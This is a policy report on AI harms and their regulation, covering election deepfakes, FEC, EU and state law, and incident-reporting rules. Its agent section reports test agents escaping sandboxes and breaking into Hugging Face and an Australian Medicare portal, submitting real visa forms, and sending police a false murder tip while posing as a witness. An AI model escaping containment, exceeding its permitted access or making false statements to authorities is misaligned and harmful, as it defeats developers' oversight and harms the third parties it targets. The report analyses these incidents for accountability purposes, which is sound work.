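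Doctors may lose skills too. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. If the tool was responsible, the FDA's injury reports would probably not show the loss of skill, because people are unlikely to report a device over an exam that didn't use it.

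### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Election advertising should be the easiest place to see epistemic harm, because campaigns pay to have as many people as possible see their ads. But the best public count of AI-made ads comes from a university, not a regulator. The Wesleyan Media Project looked for them in news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI visuals in the ads it already tracks. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 AI-made ads by May 2026 and 164 by September 4, with spending of just under $80 million.

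By October 11, political campaigns had spent more than $137 million on 220 AI-made video ads, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Spending for the midterms totaled $187 million, and about 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

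More than 70 percent of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because realistic ads without a disclaimer are harder to find than ads with one. If the project missed another 100 videos and none of them had a disclosure, the share would be at least 79 percent. Federal law does not require a disclaimer, so disclaimers cannot be used to find every AI video.

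Many of these ads probably misled nobody, such as those that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake. But Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the Senate, ran an ad with an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico. The figure wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender that Talarico had never given. Talarico accused the campaign of lying about him.

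A label would not necessarily have undone the damage. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognize an ad as AI-generated and still absorb the misinformation in it. Others may decide to believe nothing. No federal agency is responsible for measuring either effect, which would require showing the ad to some voters and not others, then comparing what they believed.

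### Where each agency stops

Several American bodies can act on some part of this harm, but each lacks at least one of the conditions for seeing the rest:

| Body | What it can act on | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | A company's false claims about its own products | Remit for campaign ads, which are not trade; recognised harm for most wrong answers |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Broadcasters and phone calls | Remit, which does not cover chatbots or social media posts |
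| Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Candidates who impersonate opponents, and fake fundraisers | Recognised harm for most deepfakes; compulsory power while the FEC lacks a quorum |
| State election officials | Undisclosed or banned deepfakes in campaign material | Remit, since many laws cover only campaigns |
| Courts in defamation suits | False statements that damage somebody's reputation | Recognised harm, since most false answers defame nobody |

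The FEC, which looks like the natural regulator of Paxton's ad, decided in September 2024 not to write a rule on AI in campaign ads. It instead issued an interpretation of existing law, which applies "irrespective of the technology used" but does not bind campaigns, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. The law bans fraudulent misrepresentation in only two situations. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the first is when a candidate or a candidate's agent pretends to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and the second concerns fundraising.

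Paxton's ad fits the first ban poorly. It put words in Talarico's mouth, but Paxton's campaign released it openly and did not present it as Talarico's own ad. A lawyer could still argue that the ban applies. An independent group that made the same video would have a simpler defense, because the ban covers only candidates and people working for them.

Even a clear violation would not have led to enforcement before the 2026 election, because the FEC lost its quorum on May 1, 2025. Its staff still accepted complaints and recommended what to do about them, but the commission could not resolve a case or write a rule, as its chair explained in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). The commission needs four votes even to open an investigation (FEC, 2026), and it had only two members weeks before the election, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). The Senate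 planned to vote on nominees who would restore the quorum on December 7, more than a month after the election, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

The FCC tried to cover part of the gap in 2024 by proposing that broadcasters disclose AI in political ads. According to Axios (2024), the FEC argued that the FCC had no jurisdiction, which the FCC disputed. The proposal would not have covered videos that campaigns post on social media.

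The FCC can act against some deceptive phone calls because it regulates the network that carries them. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer, and the FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. The agency did not need to show that the message was false or that anyone believed it.

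States have gone further, and about 29 had laws on election deepfakes in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026). Michigan requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads. Maryland bans deceptive deepfakes all year, while Texas and Minnesota ban them only for a set period before an election, which in Texas is 30 days. Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-generated video of a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" on January 21, almost six weeks before the Republican primary and so before the 30-day period began. The video had no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

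Enforcement may also come too late for voters. Oregon's Secretary of State was still investigating in July whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken the state's disclosure law, after he had already lost his May primary for Congress, according to OPB (2026). The case was the first test of the law, which passed two years earlier. Many state laws apply to campaigns and not to ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, so a supporter may be free to post the same video.

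People can sue for defamation over individual falsehoods about them, if they hear of them, but nobody has grounds to sue over a false date for a treaty. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors.

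### Why the law keeps officials out

American law is partly meant to work this way. The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech because otherwise officials would decide what is true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. The lie in that case was easy to check, but the Court still refused to remove protection for falsehood alone. Lies that cheat people out of money, defame them or mislead a court remain punishable.

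State deepfake laws are vulnerable because political speech gets the strongest protection. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a federal court blocked much of a California law against deceptive election content in 2024, finding it likely too broad because it restricted protected political speech, including satire. A court struck down a second California law, which would have made social media companies block political deepfakes, after X challenged it. Another court stopped Hawaii's law in January 2026. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that the courts worried such broad laws could discourage parody. In the case of Talarico's crayon, a judge would have to decide whether a reasonable viewer saw a lie or a crude joke.

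### Whether measuring is censoring

There is a serious argument that the government should not even estimate how much Americans are being misled. Curl and Rozenshtein think it is extraordinarily difficult to define "false" or "misleading" objectively and without politics. They also point out that the belief that misinformation is everywhere does its own damage, because it makes people doubt authentic material. An official estimate could add to that doubt, and whichever party held power would have a say in what went into it.

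An investigation can also intimidate people even if it doesn't end in a penalty. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the media, finding that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting. The FTC's proposal on chatbots with undisclosed ideological aims raises a similar worry, because commissioners from different parties would likely disagree about what counts as ideology.

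The opposing argument is that the government can measure a harm without committing to punish it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts layoffs without forbidding them. An agency could similarly measure how often chatbots get questions with settled answers wrong. For example, it could ask each of the main chatbots 20 questions about voter registration in every state once a month and publish the error rates. A wrong deadline can keep somebody from voting, and checking it requires no view about politics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would suit the job because, like the National Transportation Safety Board, it cannot penalize anyone.

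Outside tests would catch a chatbot that gives wrong voting deadlines, but not one that a company had trained to nudge users towards a candidate, because the nudging would happen in private conversations, perhaps only with some users. To detect it, an agency would need the power to demand the company's records, which raises the constitutional problem again. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report plain numbers, such as how many users asked about voting and how often the answers were wrong, would probably have a better chance of surviving a court challenge.

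The argument for measuring the accuracy of AI answers is stronger than the argument against it when the facts are settled, as with registration deadlines. It is much weaker on contested political questions, where officials are the wrong people to judge the answers. Independent researchers could judge those answers, but they would need data that AI companies have little reason to share.

### The European approach

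The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the *systemic risks* their services create, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also submit to independent audits and give some researchers access to their data. The European Commission can enforce these duties without first finding a misled voter or an unlawful post. It can therefore act on risks to the public as a whole, which American agencies mostly lack the power to consider.

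On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under these rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because it is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it does not, the rules could miss the kind of conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, since a model can argue about politics without searching the web.

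Researchers can get data in two ways. Those who meet basic conditions, including researchers at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This helps with social media, where posts are public, but much less with chatbots, whose conversations are private. To get other data, researchers must apply for vetted status and show that their work would help to detect systemic risks or judge a company's response to them. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using this second route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

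The system depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. Each company writes its own risk assessment, and a shallow assessment may leave auditors and researchers little to check. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it has been slow to do so. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years, longer than an election campaign, to fine the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

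The Digital Services Act also requires very large services to publish an archive of the ads they carry. The archive must show who paid for each ad and how many people it reached, but not whether the advertiser made it with AI. A complete archive would have saved the Wesleyan researchers some searching. OpenAI has announced that it will sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to publish one too.

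## Harm done by AI agents acting on their own

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it, but an AI agent can do harm directly because it submits forms, opens files and logs in to computers itself. Between May and August 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into a technology company and an Australian government portal, applied for American visas and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. No regulator was the first to notice any of these incidents, and only one of the victims seems to have noticed before a developer did.

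### Agents, misuse and malfunction

Harm is agentic when an AI agent does its task by taking a harmful step that neither its user nor its developer asked for. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a hotel room in a town that is fully booked. If the agent gets into a hotel's reservation system and cancels a stranger's booking to free a room, the harm is agentic. If she tells it to pay with a stolen card, that is misuse, and the police have a person to look for. If it books the wrong week, that is an ordinary malfunction, because the agent has done its task badly.

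US guidance makes a similar distinction. In October 2026 three federal agencies published advice on managing incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents (NSA, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the advice defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack a computer system is the target. The definition excludes cases that an outsider mainly caused, for example by feeding the agent hidden instructions, but includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer.

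Some people doubt that the agents deserve so much attention. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the companies ran faulty test environments rather than being outsmarted by their models, and that following years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures.

That explanation fits an earlier group of cases well. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The explanation is weaker for the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because they got around their test environment's block on direct internet access. Better security might still have stopped them. A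 regulator can use Thallam's point without settling the argument, because an inspector can more easily check whether a company sealed and monitored its tests than work out why a model did what it did.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Starting on July 8, the agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they searched for the test's answers. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

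Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI monitoring software. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and hire outside specialists, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was.

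OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 and made a public statement on July 21. The statement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had already missed several chances to intervene. According to its later technical report, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down, then resumed testing on July 7, one day before the agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. A regulator with access to these alerts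 would have had two weeks' warning of the attack, but no federal rule required OpenAI to share them.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency concerned, on September 10, and said its review had found no sign that the model reached individual patients' records (*OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, EconoTimes, 2026). The agency seems to have learned of the intrusion only then, 84 days after it happened.

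Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about two weeks later, saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The incident may also have affected three other government systems, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays, and worries, within the government.

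On July 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review had so far found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. That may well have been true, since the Medicare files held statistics. But the model had been in the portal almost six weeks earlier, and the Australian government still did not know.

Breach-notification law offered little help. Australian organisations must tell the privacy regulator about a breach of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm, but a statistics portal may contain no personal information. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the data. Services Australia held it in this case and had not noticed the intrusion.

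### The visa applications and the murder tip

An Anthropic test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

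The false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved killings and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

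An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, but the tip was marked as spam and investigators never saw it. Anthropic found it on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and objected that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The department could find the tip in its records once it knew what to look for (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

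The two Anthropic cases did little damage, but the murder tip could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them at an innocent person if it had reached them. The tip also fits the federal definition poorly. In the visa case, the model crossed from a practice site to a real one, which looks like a control incident. In the tip case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, on real websites, and broke no instruction by submitting a form, so someone could reasonably classify the tip as an ordinary malfunction caused by careless instructions.

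### Who noticed first

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the victim learned whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | The victim, within days | July 20 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | Apparently OpenAI, by September 10 | September 10 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | October 8 |
| Murder tip | July 18 | Anthropic, on September 28 | October 7 |

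Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff, and the agents' activity left more than 17,000 recorded events. Most victims have less evidence to work from. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's July cases had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. A single false form is even harder to spot because it looks like the other forms. The Philadelphia police had the tip on file for 81 days, but nothing in it linked it to an AI company.

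The developer has the best evidence because it keeps a record of what its agents did, but it still has to search that record. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of its models' activity to trace the July cases.

Slow detection caused more of the delay than slow notification. Anthropic took 72 days to find the murder tip and nine more to tell the police. A rule like NHTSA's, which gives a carmaker five days to report a serious crash after learning of it, would have shortened the delay by only four days. To shorten it much further, a rule would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they work.

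The known cases are also only those that a victim noticed, or that a developer found by searching its records and disclosed to the victim or the public. Nobody can estimate how many incidents neither side has noticed. After the July cases, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. That is more than the law requires, but Anthropic will choose the criteria.

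### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, seems the obvious law to apply to the Hugging Face attack. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026).

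Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the attack would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if a reader replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout.

Ohm's substitution of an employee for the AI agents shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds a knowing wrongdoer, which the real case lacks. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known that the servers belonged to somebody else, and a court could treat that knowledge as the company's. OpenAI's agents may have processed the same facts, but the law does not recognise software as having a guilty mind, and no person at OpenAI had asked for a break-in.

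Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, would not bring a charge under the current statute. Bailey also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that the first company whose agent did this could say it had not known such a thing was possible, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth case. This resembles the old rule that an owner who knows a dog has bitten somebody is responsible for the next bite.

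The comparison also shows the argument's limit, since the dog's owner pays damages but has not committed an assault. A company that knows its agents sometimes escape and runs them anyway is taking a risk that lawyers would usually call reckless. The hacking law punishes recklessness about the damage a hacker causes, but only after an intentional break-in. In 1986 Congress raised the standard for part of the statute from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who stray into somebody else's files by mistake. Kajunju's reasoning would probably work better in a civil suit for negligence.

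Laws against visa fraud and false police reports have a similar gap. They generally punish people who know that their statements are false, and nobody at Anthropic knew the statements existed.

The intent requirement matters less for discovering a harm than for punishing it. Hugging Face's report alerted law enforcement to a recognised crime, and investigators could have sought warrants for logs before anyone knew who was responsible. But once a company admits that its agents caused the harm by accident, a prosecutor who expects to charge nobody has little reason to keep investigating, and the company's own account may be the only one the public gets.

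Civil liability is uncertain too. There are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong or how careful a developer must be, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others nevertheless argue that existing liability law will work better than new rules. Blame can be hard to divide because both the developer and the business using an agent influence what it does. In the four cases, the company that built the agent was also running it, so these should be the easiest cases for the law. If a bank bought an agent and instructed it, the same questions would arise, and blame would also have to be divided between the bank and the developer.

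### What the FTC has asked for

On September 30 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened in the summer, into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face did not prompt the investigation, which began before the OpenAI model went rogue and also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

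In October the FTC followed up with subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

These civil investigative demands could give a federal agency its first complete view of such incidents. The FTC can ask for internal alerts like the one that OpenAI's staff set aside on June 27. METR's files may also be useful, because OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models behaved during the Hugging Face attack.

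Fitting what the FTC finds into its statute is harder. The victims were a company, an Australian agency, the State Department and a police department, and none of them had bought anything from the developer in connection with these tests. The unfairness test requires substantial injury to consumers. Hugging Face's customers could count if the intrusion had exposed their data, but a government office that received a false form fits the test poorly. A deception case may be easier, and a request for privacy policies and documents on safeguards suits that kind of case. If a company had told customers that its models were securely contained while its staff knew otherwise, the FTC could compare that promise with the alerts.

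A demand for documents is also limited to incidents that the company has already found and clues in records that someone at the agency knows how to search. If the FTC had sent its demands in August, Anthropic could have truthfully answered that it knew of no false murder tip.

### A duty without a statute

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. President Trump had formed the group at the end of September, after a series of breaches by AI models. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. They wrote that notification was "not optional" and was "a critical national security obligation".

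The statement names no law that creates the obligation, and Curi and colleagues found it unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. The task force refers to a memorandum of understanding the leading AI companies signed with the president. That agreement is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An agency has only the authority Congress gave it, and a White House task force likewise cannot make a reporting duty enforceable by announcing one. Some state laws do require AI companies to report certain incidents, under their own definitions, but the task force did not rely on them.

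The force still has some leverage because Ferguson's agency can issue subpoenas, the Pentagon is a large customer, and few companies want a public quarrel with the president. A company that has just disclosed an incident would probably comply with the force's demand. The demand is much weaker against a company that has found something embarrassing and believes nobody else will find it.

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and assigned Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government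 of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The guidance that defines a control incident appeared the next day. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that it contains ten practices, all voluntary. Companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that can't be altered undetected, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance also covers near misses, which a driverless-car company does not have to report to NHTSA, and sets up channels for sharing them with the three agencies. If OpenAI had followed the advice on restarting, it would have needed to be much surer of its fixes before July 7.

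At a White House meeting on November 12, officials from the AI task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report them. Eastland, relying on an unnamed official, describes this as a reversal of the task force's warnings a month earlier. Attendees also discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring at the time (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)).

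There is a good case for leniency toward those who report AI failures. A candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that it would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration.

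But aviation also makes some reporting compulsory. The pilot's protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents. The administration is offering AI companies leniency for reporting without any enforceable duty to report. The offer may also give them little protection, because a recommendation to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or foreign governments such as Australia's.

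### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's AI Act looks better suited to these cases. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

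The dispute is over the act's exemption for research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's prototype was a research model that the company never intended to release, and it was being tested when it attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the act therefore does not cover such testing.

The opposing argument relies on a later sentence in the same passage, which denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a working company is acting in the real world, but the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data on how a system performs. OpenAI had planned a sealed test. Read literally, the act would cover a company that deliberately tried an agent on live websites but not one that let the same agent escape from a sealed test,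 which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

The exemption also depends on timing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the murder tip, so Anthropic could not easily call that test pre-market research. The same may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's case is therefore strongest when a company was testing a model that Europeans could already use, and weakest when the model was an internal prototype. This is awkward because prototypes are often a company's most capable models and may run without the safeguards of a finished product.

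Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that as of December 4, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations but planned to open them into Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It could learn a good deal from the answers even if a court later accepted the lawyers' reading of the exemption.

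### Four British regulators and one agent

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so an agent there falls under whichever regulators cover what it does. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. In 2026 they issued a joint paper on AI agents, whose actions can fall within all four remits.

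An AI agent that arranges a holiday could involve several regulators in one afternoon. It reads the traveller's emails and passport details, which concerns the Information Commissioner. It buys travel insurance, which the Financial Conduct Authority regulates. If it favours a hotel that pays it a commission, the Competition and Markets Authority may treat that as a breach of consumer law. Ofcom could become involved if the agent works through a search service or posts on a social network. Each regulator might see only one step, which looks harmless on its own, so they need a way to share information. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum provides one, but it has no legal powers.

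Cooperation between regulators helps when several of them have authority over an agent, but sometimes none does. Suppose the Medicare intrusion had happened to a British statistics portal that held no personal data. The Information Commissioner would probably have no breach to investigate, no financial firm or customer would be involved, and Ofcom's online-safety duties would not apply. The police could investigate under the Computer Misuse Act, but that law, like its American counterpart, requires that a person knew the access was unauthorised.

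## Which AI incidents companies must report

A law that requires companies to report incidents covers any event that fits its definition, whereas a prosecutor applying a hacking law has to find a person who knew what was happening. The European Union and California have reporting laws for AI, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Their definitions differ so much that a company might have to report an event under EU law but not under California's.

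### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that involves an AI system and "directly or indirectly" causes one of a short list of harms. Under Article 73, providers of *high-risk* systems must report serious incidents. These systems form part of certain regulated products or are intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* must also report them. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. This covers the models behind the main chatbots.

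Article 55 sets no fixed deadline. It requires reports "without undue delay", in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The deadlines come from a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The first five rows of this table give the harms in the Act's own words:

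| Harm | Deadline for high-risk systems | Deadline in the code for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| "the death of a person" | 10 days | 10 days |
| "serious harm to a person's health" | 15 days | 15 days |
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | 2 days | 2 days |
| "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread | 15 days |
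| "serious harm to property or the environment" | 15 days | 15 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | Not on the Act's list | 5 days |

*Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, a suspicion is enough. The code has a similar rule. A report therefore requires much weaker evidence of causation than a lawsuit does. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

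Companies report incidents involving high-risk systems to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, and that authority must notify the European Commission. Reports on the largest models go to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, also sends the AI Office most reports on high-risk systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company (Council of the European Union, 2026). For medical devices, companies must report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

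Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably doesn't cover any systems yet, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. National authorities may not be ready either. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only eight countries that had told the Commission their contact point, three of them provisionally. It also noted that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

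The duty on the largest models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which the law defines as any of four things:

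- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit such behaviour

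A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

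The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

An analysis by the California State Assembly explains that any developer of a frontier model must report incidents under the law. Many of the law's other duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and CalMatters (2025) describes the law as aimed only at those companies. The penalties, which O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them, so a small developer that does not report an incident faces no fine under this law.

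California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law clearly applies to an unreleased prototype like the one OpenAI was testing in July 2026, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's research exemption covers such a prototype.

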